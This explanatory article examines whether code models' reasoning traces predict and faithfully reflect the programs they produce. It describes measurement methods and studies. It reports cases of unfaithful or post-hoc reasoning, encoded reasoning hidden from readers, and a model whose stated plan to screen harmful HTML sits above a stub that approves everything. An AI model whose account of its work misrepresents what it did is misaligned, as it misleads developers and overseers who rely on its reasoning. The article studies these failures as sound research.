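# Does a code model's stated reasoning predict the program it writes? How the match is measured and what the evidence shows

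## What it means for reasoning to predict a program

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from requests in ordinary language. Many code models first write a reasoning trace, which is prose in which the model works towards an answer, and then write the program. Developers read the trace to judge whether they can rely on the program, and safety researchers read it for signs of behaviour that the finished code might not reveal. Both groups assume that the trace is a guide to the program. That assumption can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and it is easy to mistake evidence of a weak version for evidence of a strong one.

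### From request to trace to program

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the request, the reasoning so far and any code already written. The reasoning is therefore available as input when the model writes the program, but the model may not use it. It isn't bound to follow its plan the way a compiler is bound to translate the source code it receives.

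Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, give the most detailed account of what such traces contain. They gave five open models (DeepSeek-R1-7B, three sizes of Qwen3, and QwQ-32B) 230 Python tasks and had two annotators label the resulting 1,150 traces by hand. The annotators identified 15 kinds of action in four phases. On the 425 traces they labelled independently, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

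A typical trace begins by restating the task and going through the function's signature and docstring, the short description at the head of a Python function. The model then plans the program by identifying a suitable library, ordering the operations, comparing methods and noting anything unclear in the request. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1-7B plans to call `os.path.exists` to check a file path and return True or False accordingly. A passage like this, which commits to how the program will work, is a stated plan. Many traces go on to draft a fragment of code or a complete function, then review it by inventing test cases, considering unusual inputs and looking for flaws. The review usually ends with a statement that the code works.

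Models differ in how much of this reasoning they write. DeepSeek-R1-7B mostly went straight from task to answer. Actions such as comparing solutions or considering edge cases appeared in only 15% to 46% of its traces, compared with more than 80% for the other models.

The review passages need some caution, because the model predicts the results of the tests it writes in a trace instead of running them. Halim and colleagues show a trace in which Qwen3-14B works through three inputs to a function for converting file sizes, gets the multiplication wrong on the third, and marks all three as correct. In another, Qwen3-1.7B writes that its code may have issues and submits it anyway.

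If a reasoning trace already contains the whole function, a close match between trace and program may show only that the model copied its own draft. The study gives inconsistent figures for how many traces include draft code, about 90% in one passage and 30% to 55% in another. Even complete drafts did not always match the final output, partly because the prompt asked for code alone and the models left out explanatory text that the draft had included.

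### Raw traces and summaries

Users of the large commercial models generally do not see the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, explains that the visible reasoning is a summary written by a different model. Recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default, and no setting returns the raw version. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and offers a summary on request. The "thought summaries" described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions of the raw text. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how services that host the company's open-weight model can return its full trace.

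A summary adds a second possible source of error. If a summary omits the handling of an empty list and the program handles it, the model may have departed from its reasoning, or the summarising model may have left it out. Someone who has only the summary cannot tell which. Outside researchers also cannot edit a raw trace that the provider keeps hidden, which is partly why so much of the research uses open models. Halim and colleagues excluded OpenAI's o-series for this reason.

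### A plan and a program that disagree

Suppose that a user asks for a function `average_valid(readings)`, which should average a list of sensor readings in which Python's `None` marks a missing value. The model's trace contains this plan: drop the `None` values, return 0.0 if nothing is left, and divide the sum by the count of valid readings. The model then writes:

```python
def average_valid(readings):
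    total = sum(r for r in readings if r is not None)
    return total / len(readings)
```

The program only partly follows the reasoning. It skips the missing values when it adds up the readings, but then it divides by `len(readings)`, which counts them, so the divisor is too large whenever a reading is missing. It also omits the check for an empty result.

### Four claims about the trace

**Alignment** is how closely the statements in the trace match what the program contains or does. In the example, alignment is partial because the program follows the instruction to drop `None` values when computing the sum but not the count, and it has no line for the case in which no values are left.

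A trace is **predictive** if someone who has read it can forecast the program, or the program's behaviour, better than someone who has seen only the request. This baseline is needed because the name `average_valid` alone suggests a sum and a division. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a test of this kind, forward simulation, in which people try to reproduce a model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. A reader who relied on the plan for `average_valid` would wrongly forecast 0.0 for an empty list.

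**Causal influence** means that changing the trace, with everything else held fixed, changes the program. To test for it, one could replace "divide by the count of valid readings" with "divide by the length of the list" and have the model write the program again. If the program divides by `len(readings)` either way, that sentence had no influence on the divisor. Models usually generate tokens with some randomness, so a fair comparison needs repeated runs.

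**Faithfulness**, the strongest of the four properties, means that a trace reflects what produced the program. Each of the other three can hold without it.

A plan can be in alignment with the code yet have played no part in producing it. This would be the case if a corrected `average_valid` followed the plan on every point, but the model had seen the function so often in training that it would have written the same lines without a trace. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that justify an answer already determined.

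Reasoning can also predict a program without being faithful to how the model produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the right answers, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. A code model could do the same by tending to add "this may have issues" to traces for tasks beyond its ability. Readers would learn to expect a crash from that phrase, and they would often be right, without learning anything about where the bug came from.

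A trace can influence the program and still misreport the reasons behind it. Suppose the user's request includes a test that expects 0.0 for an empty list. The trace does not mention the test and instead justifies the check for an empty list by saying that the average of nothing is zero by convention. If deleting that sentence makes the check disappear from the program, the sentence had a real effect, even though the test was what prompted the check. A trace might also influence the program through its wording rather than its meaning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this encoded reasoning, where the text carries information that helps the model but that a human reader cannot see.

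A mismatch is also informative. In the example, it shows that something other than the plan's sentence about valid readings must account for the divisor. The model may have fallen back on the usual ending of an averaging function, but the plan and the program alone are not enough to tell.

### Where the faithfulness question comes from

The distinction is older than reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about explanations of language-processing systems in general, and they mainly criticized researchers for confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the system reached it. They argued that human ratings of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood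 the model would not need the explanation. They also expected perfect faithfulness to be unattainable and wanted it treated as a matter of degree, so that a method could be faithful enough for a given model and task.

In 2023 the question shifted to the reasoning that language models themselves write. Lanham and colleagues credit a paper from that year by Turpin and colleagues with showing that this reasoning can be unfaithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes one way to expose the problem: plant a bias in the prompt, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. The bias can change the model's answer while the stated reasoning gives no sign of it.

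Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, none of which involved writing code. Cutting the reasoning short changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that the text merely gives the model extra computation. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which counts against the idea that the model encodes reasoning in its choice of words, at least for that model on those tasks. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. The researchers cautioned that each test can rule out one way of being unfaithful, but passing all of them would not prove that a trace is faithful.

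Later work has tried to judge single traces. Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 traces on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. The experts labelled 185 of the 790 traces that led to a correct answer unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 that led to a wrong answer faithful. If these labels can be trusted, a right answer is poor evidence of a faithful trace. The labels are open to doubt because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts looked for visible signs such as skipped steps. The experts agreed closely, with kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they may have been agreeing on whether the traces were plausible, not whether they were faithful. Such labels are probably better for catching broken reasoning than for confirming that smooth reasoning is genuine.

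### What changes when the answer is a program

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which gives a trace very little to match. A program has many parts, and a plan may contain a statement about each of them. A parser can turn the code into an abstract syntax tree, the tree of its statements and expressions, and a search of that tree will show whether any branch returns 0.0. One can also run the program and compare its results with those that the plan calls for:

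| Input | Result under the plan | Result of the program |
|---|---|---|
| `[10, 20]` | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| `[10, None, 20]` | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| `[None, None]` | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| `[]` | 0.0 | division-by-zero error |

The program matches the plan on `[None, None]` only by accident. The sum of no readings is 0, and 0 divided by the list's length of 2 is 0.0, so the program returns the planned value without the planned check. Someone who tested only the first and third inputs would conclude that the program follows the plan. The syntax tree shows that the branch is missing, but searching the tree can also raise false alarms, because differently arranged code can behave the same way. Scores that count shared words work less well here, because `readings`, `None` and the sum appear in both texts.

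Checking a program against its plan is also different from running it against the task's tests, which is how Halim and colleagues scored their models. Tests measure whether the program is correct. If the plan for `average_valid` had said to divide by `len(readings)` and the program had divided by the number of valid readings, the program would have been correct despite the wrong plan. Such a change is a silent correction if the trace doesn't mention it, and it passes the tests but counts as a mismatch in a study of alignment.

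These checks can't test every statement in a trace. For example, no input can show whether "This version is easier to maintain" is true. The checks also apply only to the finished program, while faithfulness concerns how the model produced it. Even if `average_valid` had matched the plan on every input in the table, the model might have written it without using the plan. Experiments can test for this by changing the plan and having the model write the program again.

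## Matching reasoning to code by words, syntax and behaviour

Comparing thousands of plans with their programs, too many to check by eye, requires a score that software can calculate. There does not appear to be a standard score for reasoning traces, whether based on tokens, identifiers or embeddings. The closest published measures come from code summarisation, the task of writing a short description of existing code.

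### Published measures and what they compare

In *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023), Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues tested three measures that compare a summary directly with the code. The simplest, `c_coeff`, devised by Steidl and colleagues, is the percentage of words in the summary that match a word in the code exactly or after changing one character. Another measure calculates how similar the embeddings of the summary and the code are. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and this measure takes them from CodeT5+, a general-purpose model of code. Mastropaolo and colleagues' own measure, SIDE, also compares embeddings, but takes them from a model they trained on 164,923 Java methods. The training moved each method's embedding closer to that of the summary its developer had written and further from that of another method's summary. *Not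 All Tokens Matter* (2026) repeated this training procedure with 251,820 pairs of Python code and summary.

Mastropaolo and colleagues then compared the measures with 5,201 developer ratings of machine-written summaries. After rescaling each measure to the ratings' 0-to-5 scale, they found that one more point of SIDE multiplied the odds of a one-point-higher rating for content by 1.63. The figure was 1.37 for `c_coeff` and 1.14 for CodeT5+, so counting shared words did better than a general-purpose embedding. However, SIDE gave 0.87 out of 1 to a correct but very generic summary, so a trace full of remarks like "loop over the input and handle edge cases" could also score well. SIDE also accepts at most 512 tokens of code and summary together, which is too few for a long trace.

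A score can also come from the internal activations of the model that writes the text, but this kind of score can be badly misleading. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models so that a simple classifier could recover properties of a program, such as its algorithm and running time, from a model's activations over its explanation. The score reached 98.6%. Yet when the program was a sorting function, the explanation described code that adds up a list, and explanations stated the right time complexity in only about 18% of cases. The researchers deliberately trained the models on mismatched explanations, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models. It shows that activations can hold information missing from the explanation, which is all a developer can read.

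*FLARE* (2024) comes closest to comparing text with what a program does. A model writes code in Prolog, a logic programming language, and then writes out how it expects the search for an answer to proceed. The score is the line-by-line overlap between this expected search and the real one produced by running the code. This could work for passages in which a code model simulates its own program, but a plan usually doesn't correspond line by line to what the program does when it runs.

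Several other measures have names that suggest they compare reasoning with code, but they compare other things. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "Alignment Score" that compares a model's reasoning with reference reasoning that people prefer. The paper tests the score on 1,024 multiple-choice questions, not on code generation, so the results don't show whether programs follow reasoning traces. *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "functional alignment" to mean how well the code matches the problem description, which amounts to correctness. The "Reasoning Consistency Score" in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the share of a program's blocks that a model reasons through correctly. The model is given the finished program and has to work out what it does.

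### Turning a trace into a list of steps

One can build a score for traces from standard parts, although this is a generic recipe and not a published method. The first task is to split the trace into steps, most obviously at sentence boundaries and line breaks. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) instead splits the text at tokens where the model's confidence is low. In its mathematical data, only about a fifth of those tokens were line breaks or punctuation, so the two approaches can produce quite different steps. This affects the score because a step that contains two commitments counts only once and may match even if the code fits just one of them.

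Draft code must be removed from the reasoning next, because otherwise a high score may reflect only copying. Code blocks with explicit markers are easy to delete. For loose fragments, one can check whether a line parses as Python, though short English phrases sometimes do too. Prose that follows a draft is harder to handle, since "then `kept` goes into the return line" describes code that the model has already written. A cautious researcher might score only the steps that come before the first draft.

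The remaining text contains both commitments and rejected ideas. For example, the trace for `average_valid` might include "I could use `statistics.mean`, but it raises an error on an empty list." Counting this sentence as a step would penalise the program for leaving out a function that had already been rejected. When a plan changes during the trace, only the last version should count.

A person or another language model has to separate commitments from the rest of the reasoning. *Playing Psychic* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to sort each segment of a trace under one of seven labels, including "high-level plan", "mental execution" and "test generation". Keeping only the planning segments would be a reasonable start, but it would lose changes of plan that the model makes while fixing a bug. Planning also doesn't always come in one block at the start. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient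 AI Coding* (2026) found that one model, R1-0528, moved back and forth between design, planning and verification.

Identifiers also need normalising, so that `valid_count`, `validCount` and "valid count" all become the same two words. *RENAS* (2024), which deals with renaming variables consistently, first splits the name at underscores, digits and changes of case, then puts everything in lower case, then expands abbreviations, and finally removes inflections such as the plural *s*. The name-matching library in *When Are Names Similar Or the Same?* (2022) also ignores a list of stop words. *Can Identifier Splitting Improve Open-Vocabulary Language Model of Code?* (2022) points out that splitting by case fails on a name like `httprequest`, and uses Ronin, a tool that relies on a table of common word parts.

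For the running example, the preparation leaves three steps:

1. Drop the `None` values.
2. Return 0.0 if nothing is left.
3. Divide the sum by the count of valid readings.

### Coverage and the shuffled baseline

With a list of steps and a list of code elements, such as names or operations, two simple ratios describe the match:

```
step coverage = matched steps / all steps
code coverage = code elements that some step accounts for / all code elements
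```

Low step coverage suggests claim-without-doing, where the reasoning commits to something the code does not do. Low code coverage means that much of the program has no counterpart in the plan. (Software testers use "code coverage" for something unrelated, the share of a program that their tests execute.) Unmatched code may be harmless, since few plans mention loop counters, but a reader looking for hidden behaviour would want to inspect it. Both ratios are needed because a single vague step can give full step coverage, and a rambling trace that mentions everything can give full code coverage.

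A raw ratio is hard to interpret because programs in the same language share a lot of vocabulary and structure. Researchers usually correct for this with a shuffled baseline. They pair each trace with the program for a different problem, calculate the same ratio, and subtract it from the original.

```
lift = step coverage with the trace's own program
       - average step coverage with other problems' programs
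```

How much a positive lift means depends on the other problems. If they have nothing in common with the first, almost any trace will beat the baseline just by being on topic. Mastropaolo and colleagues had a similar concern when training SIDE, because another method's summary is easy to recognise as wrong. They added harder examples, taken from comments that described less than a quarter of a method, but their results barely changed. For traces, a stricter baseline would use a program from another run on the same problem. If a trace matches its own program no better than it matches this other one, it may describe the task well but adds little about the particular program.

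### Shared words and identifiers

Suppose a step matches if it shares at least one word, name or value with the body of the program. The comparison ignores English function words, Python's control words such as `return` and `if`, and the names `average_valid` and `readings`, which come from the request. Step 1 matches on `None` and step 3 on `sum`. Step 2 has no match because 0.0 does not appear in the code, so step coverage is 2 of 3. The body contains five names and values that are not ignored (`total`, `sum`, `r`, `None` and `len`). The steps mention two of them, so code coverage is 2 of 5.

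The score correctly marks step 2 as unmatched, but it also marks step 3 as matched even though the program divides the sum by the wrong count. The wrong count is the more damaging bug because it gives a wrong average without any error message. The score is also sensitive to small choices. If `return` counted as a shared word, step 2 would match too, and the faulty program would score 3 of 3.

A shuffled pair shows how little the 2 of 3 is worth. This function solves a different problem:

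```python
def order_total(orders):
    return sum(o.price for o in orders if o is not None)
```

It also contains `None` and `sum`, so the plan for `average_valid` matches it on 2 of 3 steps as well. The lift is zero for this pairing. Most other programs would match less, so the baseline needs to average over many of them.

### Patterns in the syntax tree

A search of the abstract syntax tree looks for shared structure instead of shared words. A person or a language model must first translate each step into a pattern. Step 1 becomes a condition inside a loop or comprehension that excludes `None`, which the program has. Step 2 becomes a branch that returns 0.0, which the program lacks. The result for step 3 depends on how strict the pattern is. A loose pattern, a sum divided by a length, matches `total / len(readings)`, so the score is again 2 of 3. A strict pattern also requires the length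 to be that of the filtered list. The program doesn't match it, so the score drops to 1 of 3, which is a fair description of the code. The strict search takes more work because the software has to trace which variable holds the filtered values.

The tree also improves code coverage, because it can identify the exact expression that no step explains, here `len(readings)`. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023) describes how to link each node of a tree to the tokens at the same position in the source. Researchers could then compare the unexplained expressions with attribution scores, which estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the model's choice of a later one.

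### Expected outputs from the plan alone

The behavioural comparison ignores how the program looks. It runs the program on a set of inputs and compares the results with what the function should return according to the plan. For `[2, 4]`, both give 3.0. For `[2, None, 4]`, the plan gives 3.0 and the program 2.0. For `[]`, the plan gives 0.0 and the program crashes. For `[None]`, both give 0.0, but only by coincidence, as with `[None, None]` earlier. The program therefore matches the plan on 2 of 4 inputs, and only the match on `[2, 4]` reflects the plan.

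The result of a behavioural check depends on the inputs. A thousand random lists without a `None` or an empty list would have given perfect agreement. A sensible rule is to include, for each step, an input whose output would change if the program skipped that step or did it differently. Some steps have no such input. If a plan calls for a dictionary lookup instead of a nested loop, both give the same outputs, and only the syntax tree will show which one the model wrote. A wrong output also doesn't show which step caused it, so it makes sense to check both syntax and behaviour.

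The expected outputs must come only from the plan. This is difficult because a person or model that knows the task tends to fill gaps and fix mistakes. If the plan had been to divide by the length of the whole list, the expected result for `[2, None, 4]` would be 2.0, even though that is the wrong average. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) addresses the same problem in a study of students' wrong answers. It hides the final answer, has a model continue the flawed reasoning, and tells it to follow the student's logic without correcting the mistake. The score is the share of cases in which the model arrives at the student's wrong answer.

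*Clover* (2023) checks whether code, its description and its formal annotations agree by having GPT-4 rebuild one from another. When GPT-4 rebuilds the code from the annotations, it sees the function's signature only in anonymised form. A plan could be tested the same way, by having a second model write a program from it and comparing the outputs of the two programs. The function's name would need to be anonymised here too, because a model that saw the name `average_valid` could guess most of the program without the plan. Alternatively, one can turn the plan into assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a condition is false. Under the guidelines in *Beyond Code Generation* (2024), each condition on a function's result should check a single aspect of the program. Doing the same for a plan would help to show which step failed.

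When the same model writes the plan, the program and the tests, the tests can miss requirements that the program violates. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, had a Claude model produce all three for 30 data-analysis tasks. The programs passed their own tests on 22 tasks at first, and on 29 and 30 after two different kinds of revision, but none of the outputs matched the reference. That overstates how bad the programs were, since a match required exact column names and number formats, some of which the prompt had not specified. Better evidence comes from the first programs that passed their tests, in which the researchers found 39 violated requirements. In 13 of those cases the requirement was in the plan but no test covered it, and in another 9 the tests took their column layout from the program they were meant to check.

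Liu and colleagues also found cases in which the plan, program and tests all left out the same requirement. A behavioural alignment score would correctly show no mismatch in these cases, because the program follows the plan. The error is in the plan, and only a comparison with the task would reveal it.

### A correct program in different words

The weakness of matching by words or syntax is clearer with a program that carries out the whole plan in its own way:

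```python
from statistics import fmean

def average_valid(readings):
    kept = [x for x in readings if x is not None]
    return fmean(kept) if kept else 0.0
```

Python's `fmean` function calculates an average, so the words "sum" and "count" have no counterpart in the code, and neither does the planned division. Under the same rules as before, the two programs compare like this:

| Comparison with the plan | Program with the wrong divisor | Correct program with `fmean` |
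|---|---|---|
| Words, step coverage | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Words, code coverage | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Syntax, loose patterns | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Syntax, strict patterns | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Behaviour | 2 of 4 inputs | 4 of 4 inputs |

The word scores don't distinguish the two programs. Strict patterns rank them correctly but still give the correct program a lower score for a step that it carries out. An added rule could count `fmean` as a sum divided by a count, but no list of such rules will be complete.

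Embeddings can match pieces of code that share few tokens. *CodeBERTScore* (2023), for example, matches `os.rmdir` with `shutil.rmtree`, and `math.sqrt(x)` with `x ** 0.5`. But it only compares code with code, so someone would first have to turn the plan into code, and then it may be simpler to run both versions.

### Traces as testable programs

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, ran this kind of behavioural test on arithmetic reasoning. The traces came from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, which answered school word problems from the GSM8K dataset without writing code. Hegde's software extracted the equations from each trace and replaced every number with a reference to its source, either a quantity in the question or the result of an earlier step. This turned the trace into a small program that could take new numbers.

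One question concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model's trace multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied the remaining 41 by 2 to get $82, when the right answer is $18. Every equation in the trace is true, so checking the arithmetic finds no errors. If the price changes to $5, the program extracted from the trace gives $205. Hegde asked the model the changed question and it answered $450, so it didn't follow the procedure in its first trace.

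To test whether traces state procedures that work, Hegde compared the extracted programs' answers to changed questions with the true answers, using 1,500 traces from the training set. The programs answered the changed question correctly 77.9% of the time when the original answer was correct, and 7.2% of the time when the original answer was wrong. For this model and these problems, a trace that reached the right answer usually also described a way of getting there. This doesn't establish that the model followed the procedure internally, and Hegde treats the extracted program only as a hypothesis about the procedure the trace describes.

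When no true answer is available, the extracted program's output can only be compared with the model's own answer to the changed question. Hegde tried this on 847 test questions, of which the model had answered 31.6% correctly. When the model's new answer matched the program's output, its original answer was correct 60.6% of the time. Disagreement was much weaker evidence, since it occurred for 83.6% of wrong traces but also for 45.5% of correct ones, partly because the model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right.

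That source of noise should mostly disappear in code generation. Unless a finished program uses randomness or outside data, it returns the same result for the same input every time. Nobody has to ask the model again, so a disagreement with the plan can't come from a bad second attempt. Extracting the procedure would be harder, though. Hegde could work from equations, which are precise, but "drop the `None` values" could mean dropping them from the sum, the count or both. Even with equations, Hegde's parser could not distinguish a claim from a supposition or from a result that the model later retracted. A parser for code traces would need to make those distinctions when a model keeps revising its plan.

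## Automatic comparisons of stated intentions with finished code

Because scoring a whole plan is difficult, two studies from 2026 look for a single feature in the reasoning and then in the code. One looks for a safety check, such as a test for missing input, and the other looks for a particular optimisation, a change that makes a program run faster. Both found many programs that lacked the feature described in the reasoning, but the numbers depend heavily on the software used to count them.

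### Security instructions and small models

Developers often try to make generated code safer by adding a security instruction to the prompt. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the code written by four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop: OpenCoder, DeepCoder and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote C++ from 166 sections of eleven public requirements documents for systems such as a police case-management system, the KeePass password manager and a web store. Each model wrote code for every section twice. One prompt began with "Write C++ code." The other asked for "secure, robust, and defensive C++ code" and mentioned input validation, memory safety and safe resource handling. The prompts were otherwise the same.

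For each section, the model planned up to five functions and then wrote them one at a time. Each reply had a field for three to six short reasoning steps, followed by a field for the code. The reasoning traces in this study are therefore explanations that the model was prompted to write, one for each function. DeepCoder also writes a long thinking trace of its own before replying, which the researchers stored but did not analyse.

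The security instruction raised the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention from 7.1% to 18.1%, and most of that rise remained after the researchers deleted phrases copied from the prompt. However, the reasoning did not become noticeably better targeted. The rise was about as large for requirements with no security content as for those that dealt with matters like passwords and permissions. The share of steps that referred to a concrete piece of code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%. Mahmud and colleagues think this fits a model that adds cautious language whenever a prompt tells it to be careful.

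The effect on the code was smaller. Under both prompts, more than a quarter of the functions were stubs, with an empty body, a placeholder or something trivial like a constant return value. No model's code compiled for more than 22% of the sections. After two rounds of repair, in which the models were given the compiler errors, more than 80% of sections were still unusable. Two analysis tools run on the few usable programs found no clear security difference between the prompts.

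### The follow-through rate

To connect the reasoning with the code, Mahmud and colleagues gave each function two flags. The mention flag is on if any reasoning step contains a term such as "validate", "check whether", "ensure", "null", "empty" or "exception". The code flag is on if the function body, ignoring comments, contains at least one of the following:

- a test for a null or empty value
- a size comparison
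- a `throw` or `catch`, which C++ uses to signal and handle errors
- a call to `.at()` or `find()`
- an `if` on a comparison that leads to a return or an error

The comparison excludes functions whose bodies contain only placeholder comments. This leaves 1,982 functions under the general prompt and 2,020 under the secure one.

The follow-through rate is the percentage of functions that contain a check when their reasoning mentions one. It was 33.5% under the general prompt and 49.9% under the secure prompt. When the reasoning did not mention a check, 12.9% and 16.7% of functions contained one. A check is therefore more likely when the reasoning mentions one, but at least half of the functions whose reasoning does so contain no check that the software can recognise.

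These rates are higher because they leave out the empty functions. Including them, the reasoning mentions a check for 1,128 functions under the general prompt and 1,584 under the secure one. If the empty functions count as failures, follow-through drops to about 29% and 43%, respectively (calculated from the study's figures).

One function shows how wide the gap can be. Under the secure prompt, the smaller Qwen model had to write a function that validates the HTML of a website. Its reasoning proposes to parse the HTML to make sure that it is well formed and to scan it for harmful content, and it names libraries for both jobs. The body of the function consists of comments and `return true`. In outline, with an invented name, parameter and comments, it looks like this:

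```cpp
bool validateHtml(const std::string& html) {
    // parse the HTML
    // look for harmful content
    return true;
}
```

The function compiles but approves every page. A developer who read only the reasoning would think that the program screens out harmful content. The plan also mistakenly lists libcurl, which transfers data over a network, among the libraries for finding harmful content.

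### How much a mention is worth as evidence

The difference between functions with and without a mention grew from 20.6 percentage points under the general prompt to 33.3 under the secure one. It would be natural to conclude that a mention became a better sign of a check. The underlying counts point the other way. They can be worked out from the published rates, give or take a function or so for rounding:

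| Prompt | Reasoning | Check in code | No check in code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Mentions a check | 324 | 642 | 966 |
| General | No mention | 131 | 885 | 1,016 |
| Secure | Mentions a check | 685 | 687 | 1,372 |
| Secure | No mention | 108 | 540 | 648 |

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The term is common in medicine, where, as the clinical guide *Likelihood ratios* defines it, it is the probability of a test result in a patient with a disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. Here the "disorder" is a check in the code, and the "test result" is a mention in the reasoning. A ratio of 1 means that the mention tells a reader nothing. The following ratios are arithmetic from the table, not figures that Mahmud and colleagues report:

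```
Mention of a check
  general prompt:  (324 / 455) / (642 / 1527) = 0.712 / 0.420 = 1.69
  secure prompt:   (685 / 793) / (687 / 1227) = 0.864 / 0.560 = 1.54

No mention of a check
  general prompt:  (131 / 455) / (885 / 1527) = 0.288 / 0.580 = 0.50
  secure prompt:   (108 / 793) / (540 / 1227) = 0.136 / 0.440 = 0.31
```

To use the ratio, a reader multiplies it by the odds of a check before seeing the reasoning. Under the general prompt, 455 functions have a check and 1,527 do not, so these odds are 0.30. Multiplying by 1.69 gives odds of 0.50, or a probability of about one in three, which is the follow-through rate.

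*AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, an article on medical test statistics, gives a rule of thumb that a positive result with a ratio below 2 is hardly informative. The ratio for mentioning checks was below 2 under both prompts. For a negative result, the article's range for moderate evidence of absence is 0.2 to 0.5. The ratio for not mentioning checks was at the edge of that range under the general prompt and well inside it under the secure prompt.

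The gap widens almost entirely because functions whose reasoning doesn't mention a check fall further below the overall rate. Under the general prompt, 23% of all functions had a check. The rate was 10.6 points higher when the reasoning mentioned one and 10.1 points lower when it didn't. Under the secure prompt, 39% of all functions had a check. The rate was 10.7 points higher with a mention, almost the same as before, but 22.6 points lower without one. The secure prompt led the models to mention checks for many more functions, including 56% of those without any check, up from 42%. This made a mention less distinctive. Functions without a mention became rarer, and a missing mention became a stronger sign that the code had no check.

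The same calculation for each model shows where a mention loses its value. Each cell gives the general prompt first and the secure prompt after the arrow (arithmetic again):

| Model | Functions whose reasoning mentions a check | Ratio for a mention | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 61% → 82% | 1.74 → 1.35 | 0.23 → 0.21 |
| OpenCoder | 34% → 46% | 1.94 → 2.10 | 0.64 → 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 48% → 55% | 1.53 → 1.50 | 0.59 → 0.52 |
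| Qwen 3B | 52% → 81% | 1.68 → 1.30 | 0.45 → 0.26 |

The security instruction affected Qwen 3B's reasoning the most, and under that instruction its mentions of checks were the weakest evidence in the table. OpenCoder mentioned checks least often, and its mentions were the strongest evidence. The numbers per model are small, so the exact order may be partly due to chance. Still, the pattern is a reason not to be reassured by security-conscious reasoning when the prompt has asked for it.

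Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the reasoning does not predict the code well enough to serve as evidence about it. This is slightly too strong as a general statement, because the lack of any mention of a check in the trace is moderately informative. The conclusion seems about right for traces that do mention a check, which is the case that matters most to a developer.

### What the two flags can miss

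Any check counts, so a function is recorded as following through even if its reasoning mentions validating a password and its code only tests whether a list is empty. A Python version of the flags would also pass the faulty `average_valid` from the running example, because its plan mentions `None`, Python's null value, and its code tests `r is not None`. The flags would not show that the planned handling of an empty result is missing. Calls to `find()` also count as checks, although programs often use `find()` for ordinary searching. The true rate at which the code contains the particular check that the reasoning describes could therefore be well below 49.9%.

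Other errors make the models look worse than they are. The code flag may miss a check that a helper function carries out. The mention flag can respond to a step that promises no check, such as one that starts with an empty list, because the step contains the word "empty". It also responds to "ensure", which Mahmud and colleagues removed from their lists of security terms after two human annotators rejected it as too generic. The annotators checked a sample of the security labels and stub labels but not the follow-through flags, so the net effect of these errors is unknown. If the flags err at random, accurate flags would give a likelihood ratio further from 1 than the figures above.

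The comparison also lacks a baseline for what a reader could have guessed without the reasoning. The purpose "Validates the HTML content of a website" can lead a model both to mention checking in its reasoning and to write code that checks. A fairer test would compare functions that have the same purpose but differ in whether the reasoning mentions checking.

These models are very small, and most of their code did not compile. Each model ran once per section and prompt, in one programming language. Mahmud and colleagues suggest requiring a function to pass a follow-through test before accepting it. Even this crude version of the test would have rejected the HTML validator, but a test that accepts any check would also pass many functions that don't do what the model said they would.

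### Commitments to an optimisation

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, tested larger models on a more specific feature. Their benchmark, PatternBench, has 1,244 slow C programs, each with a faster hand-written version. Compilers can speed up many programs automatically, so the researchers kept only cases where the hand-written version was still faster after compiler optimization. The programs need changes such as a better algorithm or a different way of storing data, and more than half need several changes at once.

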